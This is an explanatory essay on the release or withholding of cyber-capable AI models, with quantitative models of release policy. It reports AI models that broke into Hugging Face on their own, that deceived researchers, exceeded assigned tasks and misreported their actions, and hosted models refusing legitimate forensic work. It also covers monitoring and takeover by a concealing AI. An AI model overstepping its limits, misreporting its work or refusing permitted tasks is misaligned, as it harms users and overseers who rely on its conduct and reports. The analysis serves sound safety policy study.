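The estimates differ mainly because they come from different tests. AISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on narrow tasks than on long simulated attacks, where a model has to sustain a plan. It also found that the gap had narrowed since the open models released between January and September 2025, which were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier.

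A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. In CAISI's tests on ExploitGym, another benchmark for building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best American model scored 44.4%. Open models also differ from one another. CAISI measured Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, about half what GLM-5.3 scored soon afterwards.

Some security specialists conclude that keeping the best models from attackers is pointless. Uren (2026) argued in June, two months before GLM-5.3, that progress in open models had made the debate about Mythos moot. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, wants to move beyond the focus on denying attackers access. They are right that organisations have to prepare for capable attackers now. But Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws before GLM-5.3 was available, and attackers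 could no longer use the ones the partners repaired.

### Can restrictions wait for visible harm?

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects dangerous open models to cause damage but thinks campaigners should not try to ban them in advance. He argues that the public hates paying for protection against a disaster that has not happened yet, but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has. He concludes that campaigners should use their limited influence to push for early action only where the first visible harm would come too late.

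He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case. A system clever enough to take control would hide its intentions until it expected to succeed, so there might be no warning, and the research needed to prevent it could take years. By contrast, if criminals use open models to break into companies, the damage may run to billions of dollars, but governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

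Bioterrorism is the hardest case for Alexander. He observes that most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and that the median attack in Wikipedia's list killed nobody. AI would presumably make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and a small AI-assisted attack would be enough to frighten governments into a ban. Alexander concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack before a large one. But he argues that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking will have alarmed people by then.

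A hypothetical calculation shows how much this reply matters. Suppose somebody attempts a biological attack once every five years on average, and AI takes two years to go from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous. There is about a 67% chance that nobody attempts an attack in those two years, and so that there is no warning. If AI triples the rate of attempts, the chance falls to 30%, which is still a large risk when the next attack could kill thousands of people.

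His argument about hacking is stronger, but it assumes that people will notice the harm and know what caused it. He says that hundreds of people are hacked every day. If open models raised that number by a few per cent each month, there might never be a single shocking event, and investigators often could not tell which model an attacker had used. A ban could stop the next release, but criminals would keep the models they had already downloaded, so waiting is reasonable only if society can live with the models already published.

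Supporters of open models have their own reason to dislike this plan, because a government that writes a law in a panic is likely to make it broader than it otherwise would, and could ban harmless models along with dangerous ones. These supporters might do better to accept narrow rules now, such as testing for specific abilities before release. Alexander would reply that most of them aren't willing to accept any now. He also wants to give them a chance to prove him wrong, because he thinks open models could keep people from depending on a few companies for an essential technology.

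His advice is for campaigners deciding what to lobby for. It doesn't justify a developer releasing a model first and waiting for people to be harmed, because delaying a model or reducing its abilities doesn't use up anyone's political influence.

### What Beijing wants from open models

Any restriction would depend heavily on China, whose companies make the strongest open models. The Chinese government has encouraged open release. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for open-source projects with international influence and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to them. Open models help Chinese companies win users abroad, including some who would not send their data to a server in China.

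The Chinese government also worries about security. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was weighing the risks of open weights against its innovation strategy, and that analysts thought regulation might soon change as models like GLM-5.2 approached the frontier.

On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malware, and would restrict exports of automated tools for finding security flaws, according to InternetUA. The ministry's stated reason is the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems. But the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports, as AsiaOne reports in *Beijing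 seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

The draft suggests that Beijing wants to keep the benefits of open release while gaining some control over the most dangerous abilities. It could not affect GLM-5.3, whose weights were already public. Its effect on later models would depend on whether officials treat a general model that is good at hacking as a tool for finding flaws. If they did, a developer would have a strong commercial reason to remove that skill before applying for a licence. The draft probably did not prompt Moonshot to filter its data, since the company announced the finished model only eight days later.

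## Models that OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic host their best models themselves, so they can change their decisions about access later, which Z.ai and Moonshot could not do once they had released their models openly. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both used this control several times to hold models back.

OpenAI and Anthropic held models back for three reasons. A company may fear that other people will misuse the model, for instance to break into computers. It may find that the model itself is unreliable and could harm someone who gave it an innocent task. Or it may want time for defenders to repair their systems or for its own staff to build better safeguards, which helps only if they do that work. Vetting users reduces misuse, but it doesn't help with an unreliable model, which may overstep a trustworthy user's instructions too.

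| When in 2026 | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders | Misuse by others, time to prepare |
| Summer | OpenAI pauses some training for its Astra models | Unreliability, time to prepare |
| September | OpenAI limits the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to trusted testers | Misuse by others |
| September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Unreliability |
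| By November | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Misuse by others |
| November | Anthropic delays training its next model | Time to prepare |

### Claude Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not offer it to the public. The company was concerned that the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. To give defenders a head start, it shared the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations.

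The partners used the model to scan their own code. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each. Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

The figure of 10,000 counts flaws that partners found, and each one still had to be repaired. Finding flaws had become much faster, but repairing them still took people's time. Apple, one of the partners, limited submissions to its bug bounty programme in the summer because it was struggling with the volume, according to MacRumors (2026). So the head start probably made defenders safer by less than readers might infer from the figure.

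Anthropic kept the limit for months. On 7 August only selected companies could use Mythos, and Mythos Preview was still for partners only after 1 September, according to mythos.one's unofficial guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*. By then Anthropic also had a version for the public. The guide describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can pay to use Fable 5.1, which either refuses high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to a different Claude model. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is only for vetted organisations.

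Comparable models appeared while the limit was in force. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. The model came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests of exploit writing. The 150 organisations that joined in June therefore had less than three months before anyone could download a model with similar ability.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after slowing the release to do more safety testing. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The model went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying customers were due to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*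 (2026). OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

Mythos Preview is a better example of a useful delay than GPT-2, because Anthropic gave the model to people who could use it to repair software before attackers had anything similar. But Anthropic decided who counted as a defender, so Z.ai's point about small security teams and open-source developers still applies.

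### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

In July, during an internal OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model went beyond their task and broke into Hugging Face on their own. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026), and has since deactivated the unreleased model.

The company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. OpenAI says it used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developer and users intend. It held back some larger training runs for later versions of Astra until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slower pace to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level.

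By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it was monitoring everything the model did during internal use, including its written reasoning. It had also introduced an alignment test that could stop its own staff from using a new model. An unreliable agent can do damage inside the company before any customer has access to it, as the July break-in showed.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release in late September. In testing, the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had taken actions outside its assigned tasks. The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

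Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. The two failures are worse together because a false report can hide an unauthorised action until it is too late to reverse. For example, if an agent asked to tidy a folder also deletes a shared archive but reports only the tidying, the owner may not notice until the backup needed to restore the archive has expired.

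"Worse than its predecessor" gives only the direction of the change. A model that oversteps twice as often as its predecessor might do so in 2 tasks out of 10,000 or in 1 task out of 10, and the second would be far more dangerous. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. He still thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, and compared releasing it to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

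Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected Baronchelli's comments with those of other researchers. He added that tests of a single agent cannot always predict how a group of agents will behave, so one agent's disregard for limits could spread through a group. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step and asked for enforceable government rules.

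Barez also warned that a developer can train a model to do better on the tests it failed without removing the cause of the behaviour. OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December. To show by Barez's standard that it had solved the problem, OpenAI would have to show improvement in situations that the training had not covered, as well as better scores on the same two evaluations.

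OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but held back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was at the highest level of danger for hacking, but OpenAI believed it could control misuse with filters, monitoring and limits on access. Those measures work less well against a model that misleads its own user. A filter can recognise a request to attack a bank, but a request to tidy a folder looks harmless, and the user may be relying on the model's account of what it did.

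### What Anthropic delayed in November

In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced several delays. The essay describes separate decisions about different models, though some headlines called them a pause in the release of Anthropic's next model.

In one case, Anthropic delayed a model before training had begun, moving the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It wanted at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

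*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of finished frontier models because its misuse filters, or classifiers, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause delayed some launches and has no fixed end date; it will last until the classifiers improve. A company that sells one version of a model to everyone and another to vetted defenders depends heavily on such filters because they make the public version safer.

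Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

In recent months the company had also transferred dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. These transfers make the six-week training delay more convincing, because a delay achieves little if nobody works on the problems.

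### Why six weeks may gain only three days

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

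The estimate assumes that research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas with the models they already have and apply what they learn to the training run that begins in January. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers if it had arrived six weeks earlier. In a simplified example where the new model would make research 7% faster, the company would lose about three days of progress by going without it for 42 days. If the company had also stopped all its research, it would have lost much closer to the full six weeks.

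Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lifland thinks the calculation slightly underestimates the delay. He is more hopeful about waiting periods like Anthropic's 14-day experiment.

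| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

A waiting period applies again to each new model, which increases the total delay to progress. Lifland assumes that companies keep to it throughout the period when AI increasingly automates AI research, and the resulting figures have wide margins of uncertainty. Gould and Bostock point out that the effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

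The estimate of two to three days is a good reason to doubt that the six-week training delay slows AI by a full six weeks. But it is a poor measure of whether the delay was worthwhile, because Anthropic said it wanted the time to protect the weights and improve alignment before training. If spies would otherwise have stolen the new model, six weeks of security work could matter a great deal even if progress barely slowed.

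The two sides disagree more deeply about how much time safety work needs. Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. By either estimate, the measures announced in November provide only a small part of the time needed.

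### Publicity and market position

Critics suspect that companies hold models back partly to look powerful or responsible. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compares Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview to the way OpenAI promoted GPT-2 while withholding it. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's test results although most people could not use the model, and record scores attract attention to a company even when its model is not for sale. On one difficult exam, Mythos Preview scored 64.7%, against 53.1% for the next-best model.

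An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic has built a safety narrative through its defence work, its position in cybersecurity and its policy campaigns, and that this narrative strengthens its place in the market.

The danger from Mythos Preview was more than publicity, however. Partners used it to find thousands of serious flaws, and another developer later built a model with similar abilities, GLM-5.3. The suspicion is stronger for the choice of partners, because early access to a powerful security tool is valuable and many of the launch partners were already among the largest technology companies. The Linux Foundation's inclusion and the expansion in June reduce this concern but don't remove it.

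OpenAI probably didn't cancel GPT-6.1 Astra for publicity, since it had to admit that its newest model was more deceptive than the one it was selling. But the company also had commercial reasons to cancel it. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. After the Hugging Face break-in, another incident would also have been very damaging to a company preparing to go public. Because the cancellation served both OpenAI's interests and public safety, it is weak evidence of what the company would do if the two conflicted.

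Misuse is a harder test of a company's motives. Criminals may use a model to attack a hospital that was never the developer's customer. The developer loses sales by waiting for better filters and gains little directly from preventing such attacks. Anthropic's pause on general release is therefore better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's cancellation, provided the pause delayed products that were otherwise ready.

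The timing of Anthropic's announcement has encouraged suspicion. The company began trading on 19 November after raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's essay eleven days later. Anthropic was also under pressure from former allies. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the share sale, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

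The rise in the share price shows only that the delay did not frighten investors. They may also have been reacting to a rumour, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that the company had found ways to break encryption. Anthropic has not always taken the chance to look cautious. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were then preparing to sell shares.

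In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that would favour it. He does not deny that caution can benefit a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His strategy depends on safety giving a company some advantage, because otherwise competitors would have no reason to copy its practices. As with GPT-2, a delay that benefits the company can still be sincere.

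In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, Archimedes questioned whether the training delay is real. The commenter asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be due to spend the next weeks refining them anyway, in which case the delay would set the company back very little. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

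Anthropic could answer the doubt better through outside evaluators than by relying on a whistleblower. It has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access to its models similar to an employee's. If they could also see the company's training schedule from before November, and were free to publish what they found, they could report whether Anthropic had really planned to start the run that month.

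## When withholding delays harm, and whom it delays

When a builder withholds an AI model, people who can get something similar elsewhere lose little, while everyone else has to wait. Withholding therefore does the most good when most of the people who have to wait would do harm with it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns this idea into a calculation that compares ways of releasing a dual-use model.

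### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to seek a substitute. They might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, or use a similar model released abroad. Opportunistic misusers do harm mainly when it takes little money or effort, and they usually have no substitute. Defenders include small organisations and volunteers who maintain free software, and many of them lack the adversaries' alternatives.

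The builder chooses among four policies: controlled access (hosting the model or limiting it to approved users); a period of early access for defenders, followed by open release; immediate release of weights with safeguards; and immediate release of weights with minimal restrictions.

### What release adds to each group

Commey assumes that a group without a substitute finds one at a constant rate, λ, so its expected wait is 1/λ. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. These rates are illustrative, not measured.

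With a constant rate, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), and the chance that it has one is 1 − e^(−λt). If the builder releases the model, the group has the capability for certain. Release therefore adds 1 − (1 − e^(−λt)), which is just e^(−λt). Multiplying by q, the usefulness of the capability to that group, gives the amount that release adds by time t:

q · e^(−λt)

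If q is 1 for everyone, after one year release adds about 0.39 (e^−0.95) for adversaries and 0.50 (e^−0.70) for defenders. Opportunists with no substitute have a λ of zero, so release adds the full 1.0 for them. After three years, it adds only 0.06 for adversaries and 0.12 for defenders, but still 1.0 for those opportunists.

Defenders gain more from release than sophisticated adversaries do, because the adversaries would more often have found a substitute. This doesn't settle whether to release, because the numbers measure capability, not harm. Suppose each unit of capability lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets sophisticated adversaries cause. After one year, defenders' gain exceeds the adversaries' by 0.11. Opportunists gain 1.0, so they would cancel that advantage if they did just 11% as much harm per unit as the adversaries do. This comparison leaves out the fact that nobody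 can recall released weights, which counts against release, and benefits such as privacy and local control, which count for it.

Adversaries can gain more from release than defenders even when they find substitutes faster, if the capability is useful enough to them. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (λ of 2 against 0.5), but the capability is five times as useful to adversaries. After a year, release adds 0.68 for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders.

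### The speed above which open release does better

The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less harm withholding prevents. Commey gives later harm less weight than immediate harm, using a discount rate ρ of 0.35 a year. If sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, controlled access prevents a share ρ/(λ+ρ) of the discounted harm they would do with an openly released model. At the baseline λ of 0.95, that share is only 27%.

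For example, suppose sophisticated adversaries would do 100 units of harm with the released model, and the other effects of open release have a net benefit of 40 units. Open release is better if controlled access would prevent less than 40 units of the adversaries' harm, which happens when λ is above 0.525 a year (an expected wait of less than about 23 months). If the net benefit is 20 units, the threshold rises to 1.4 a year (a wait of less than about 9 months). At the baseline rate, open release is better in the first case and worse in the second.

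Commey writes the threshold as λ* = ρθ/(1−θ), where θ is the net loss from open release if adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the harm they would do with the model. In the 40-unit example, θ is 60/100, so the threshold is 0.35 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.525. There is no threshold if the other effects of release are harmful on balance, because controlled access is then better however quickly adversaries could find a substitute. There is also none if those effects are worth more than 100 units, because open release is then better even if adversaries would never have found one.

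### The chance that a defender-first window works

A defender-first window gives defenders a head start only if they finish protecting their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey assumes that defenders finish at a constant rate, μ. The chance that they finish around time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute then is e^(−λt). Multiplying these and adding up over a window of length τ gives the chance of success:

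μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders beat adversaries if the window never closes. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose, for example, that μ is 4 a year, so defenders need three months on average, and that the window also lasts three months. With λ at 0.95, defenders have about a 57% chance of success. There is a 14% chance that adversaries find a substitute first and a 29% chance that the window closes before either side finishes. With Commey's own baseline of 2.5 for μ, the chance of success falls to about 42%.

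| Length of window | μ = 4, λ = 0.95 | μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 | μ = 4, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 14% | 9% | 13% |
| Three months | 57% | 42% | 43% |
| Six months | 74% | 60% | 49% |
| One year | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| No end | 81% | 72% | 50% |

Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 is too short in every column. In the last column, where adversaries are as fast as defenders, extending the window beyond six months barely helps. The percentages apply only to the selected defenders. If those defenders run 40% of the systems at risk, a 57% chance of success means that about 23% of all at-risk systems are protected in time, on average.

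Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of μ. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, which would put μ at about 26 a year. But maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. By 2 November they had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws of all severities, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. Many of those reports were recent and some may be mistaken, so the count does not show how many flaws will stay open, but it suggests that the two-week average describes only the flaws people fix promptly.

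Companies that repair their own code can be much faster. They used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Users still have to install each patch, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that AI can turn security fixes into working attacks before users receive the update. A realistic μ therefore has to measure the time until installation.

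*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for defender-first windows. It models a race in which an attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. A better AI model speeds up both sides, but the attacker has fewer steps and still tends to finish first. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview in the calculation, attacks became more frequent and defenders were hardly better off. Giving defenders the newer model first was the best policy in 80% to 95% of runs with varied inputs. For Mythos Preview, the best window was 168 days.

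Landolt and colleagues caution that 168 days is not a precise recommendation. They decided themselves how heavily to weigh the downsides of delay, and they estimated the AI models' abilities by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts. They also assume that attackers cannot get the new capability until the laboratory releases it. A 168-day window from Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April would have ended on 22 September, about a month after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download. Commey's formula is more useful here because it accounts for such substitutes.

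### Which policy comes out best

With the baseline inputs, Commey's full calculation ranks a defender-first window of 1.72 years slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted weights. Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation, because the calculation capped the window at two years and the result is close to that limit.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and each policy came out best in some of them.

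| Policy | Where it tends to win | Share of combinations won |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Moderate opportunistic misuse, especially if adversaries find substitutes quickly | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | Higher misuse, but broad access is still valuable to defenders | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Severe misuse and adversaries who are slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Very little misuse for safeguards to prevent | 6.8% |

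These shares depend on the range Commey allowed for each input, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access won 32.3% of the combinations, almost as many as safeguarded open weights. The share for controlled access depended more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on the speed of adversaries. When misuse was in the bottom quarter of its range, the share was only 2.5%, but it reached 38.2% when misuse was in the top quarter. Between the slowest and fastest quarters for adversaries, it fell only from 25.3% to 12.9%.

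Every policy comes out best under some values of the calculation's 13 adjustable inputs, which is unsurprising with so many. The result still counts against claims that withholding is always futile or that open release is always reckless. Anyone defending either claim would have to show that the real inputs fall in the part of the range that supports it.

### Assumptions that could change the answer

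Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but a single open release can give both a substitute on the same day, as GLM-5.3's did for anyone able to run it. With independent searches at the baseline rates, there is a 30% chance that after a year adversaries have a substitute and defenders do not. If 0.6 of each group's yearly rate instead comes from open releases that reach both at once, that chance falls to about 15%. Assuming independence therefore makes withholding look somewhat worse for defenders than it is.

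The constant rate is also doubtful. It implies that some adversaries find a substitute in the first week and that 39% still have none after a year. In 2026 open models have followed closed ones with a steadier lag, which Epoch AI puts at four months on average. If a substitute reliably arrives after five months, none will appear during a three-month window, and extending the window beyond five months gives defenders no further head start.

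In the calculation, access is all or nothing, but real substitutes are often partial. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. GLM-5.2 might be an adequate substitute for an attacker who only needs to get into a network, but not for one who needs to complete the whole operation.

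Commey's baseline also assumes that safeguards on open weights deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though experts can remove them. That assumption may hold only until someone posts an altered version, which happened within days for GLM-5.3.

The least certain input is the irreversible loss from publishing weights. Commey sets it at 0.38 for safeguarded open weights and at zero for controlled access, in units with no direct real-world meaning. Raising the 0.38 to about 0.73, with nothing else changed, would put controlled access ahead of safeguarded open weights. No data show which figure is closer to the truth, and for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a builder could reasonably choose a much higher one. Commey also assumes that safeguarded open weights bring more than four times the yearly benefit of controlled access, and this assumption matters just as much.

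### When publication helps defenders

Defenders may gain little from a published model even if they receive it quickly. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. How much either side gains depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Defenders also need people to work on a solution, and that solution must be effective and practical to spread.

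Publishing software flaws often helps defenders because a patch can take only weeks to write, fixes the flaw completely and may install itself. Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locking system. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are even harder to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People have good reasons to trust a familiar voice, and a software update can't change that.

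One analysis tentatively concludes that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The argument is strongest for fake voices and text. It applies less directly to models such as GLM-5.3 that attack software, because people can patch software, though the backlog in Anthropic's count shows how slow patching can be. The analysis also leaves out the wider benefits of publication, so it is not enough on its own to settle whether to publish.

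Shevlane and Dafoe also give a reason to lower the figure of 1.0 for opportunists. They argue that publication helps most in a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Someone who cannot set up a large model gains little from its weights, even if they have no substitute. If only 30% of opportunists could use the model, release would add an average of 0.30 across the group. Who benefits therefore depends on what a builder publishes. Weights help people who could not afford to train a model, while an easy-to-use tool such as OpenClaw also reaches people with little technical skill.

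### "Someone else will release it"

Builders often defend a release by saying someone else will soon publish the same thing. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen said something similar about GPT-2, and Peter Steinberger about OpenClaw. Tech Policy Press makes a related argument about regulation, pointing out that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot are mostly outside the US government's reach.

The argument against withholding is strongest when dangerous groups already have a substitute, because withholding cannot take it away from them and may leave defenders worse off. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff asked hosted models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Gomes (2026) adds in *The Open-Weight Paradox*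 that restrictions alone may make AI use harder to see without reducing the risk proportionately.

But builders often use the argument when the substitute is only expected. If adversaries would wait six months on average, λ is 2 a year, and there is a 61% chance that they still have no substitute after three months. A delay could protect people during that time. The substitute must also be available to the same people. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some people considered GPT-5.5 as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. But GPT-5.5 is a hosted model, so a criminal who wants weights that nobody controls would find it a poor substitute.

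The prediction that someone else will publish can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose five companies have similar models, and each has a 30% chance of publishing within a year for its own reasons. Each company estimates a 76% chance that at least one of the other four will publish. If they all treat this as a reason to publish now, the capability becomes public today. If they all ignore it, there is a 17% chance that nobody publishes that year, and even if someone does, defenders gain some time before the release.

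A release can also speed up the competitors it is meant to get ahead of. Commey's calculation keeps λ the same whatever the builder decides, but part of a competitor's progress comes from copying the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that such diffusion accounts for 81% of a follower's initial catch-up progress after the leader halts. This figure comes from a model's assumptions, not direct measurement, but if it is roughly right, withholding ideas as well as weights would make adversaries wait longer.

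Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set aside the argument that someone else will release a similar model anyway, and to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good rule when the other release is only a prediction, because other builders are making predictions too. It goes too far when an equally capable and equally accessible model is already public, since withholding another one protects almost nobody.

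### What the cases measure

The cases supply some of the inputs that Commey's calculation needs, but mostly as single observations.

| Input | What the cases supply | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' wait for a substitute | About six months from GPT-2's announcement to a public full-size copy; under five months from Mythos Preview's announcement to GLM-5.3's weights | How soon hostile groups get one by any route, including theft |
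| Defenders' wait for a substitute | Hugging Face could turn to GLM-5.2 during an emergency | The usual time and cost for small organisations, and how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work |
| Speed of protection | 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched by November 2026 | The time from getting a model to having protection installed |
| Opportunistic misuse | Altered copies of GLM-5.3 within days | How many people start attacking only because a model is public, and how much harm they do |
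| Value of broad access | Outsiders found and helped fix flaws in OpenClaw | How much protection extra users add, and whether the capability does more for attack or defence |
| Irreversible loss | No direct evidence | Its likely size |

*How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed closed ones by 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public ones. These figures don't measure when a particular group could use a model in an attack or to protect a system.

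Commey recommends recording four dates for every model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when its weights were published, and when each group could actually use it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and opened hosted access on 16 July 2026, then published the weights on 27 July. It recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run them, so a small hospital may still be unable to use them.

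## How an individual's decision differs from a company's

Commey's calculation works the same way for a student as for a multibillion-dollar company, because it includes only a release's effects on other people. In practice it matters a great deal who the builder is, because a company usually knows more about its tool before release than a student does and has more ways to respond if something goes wrong.

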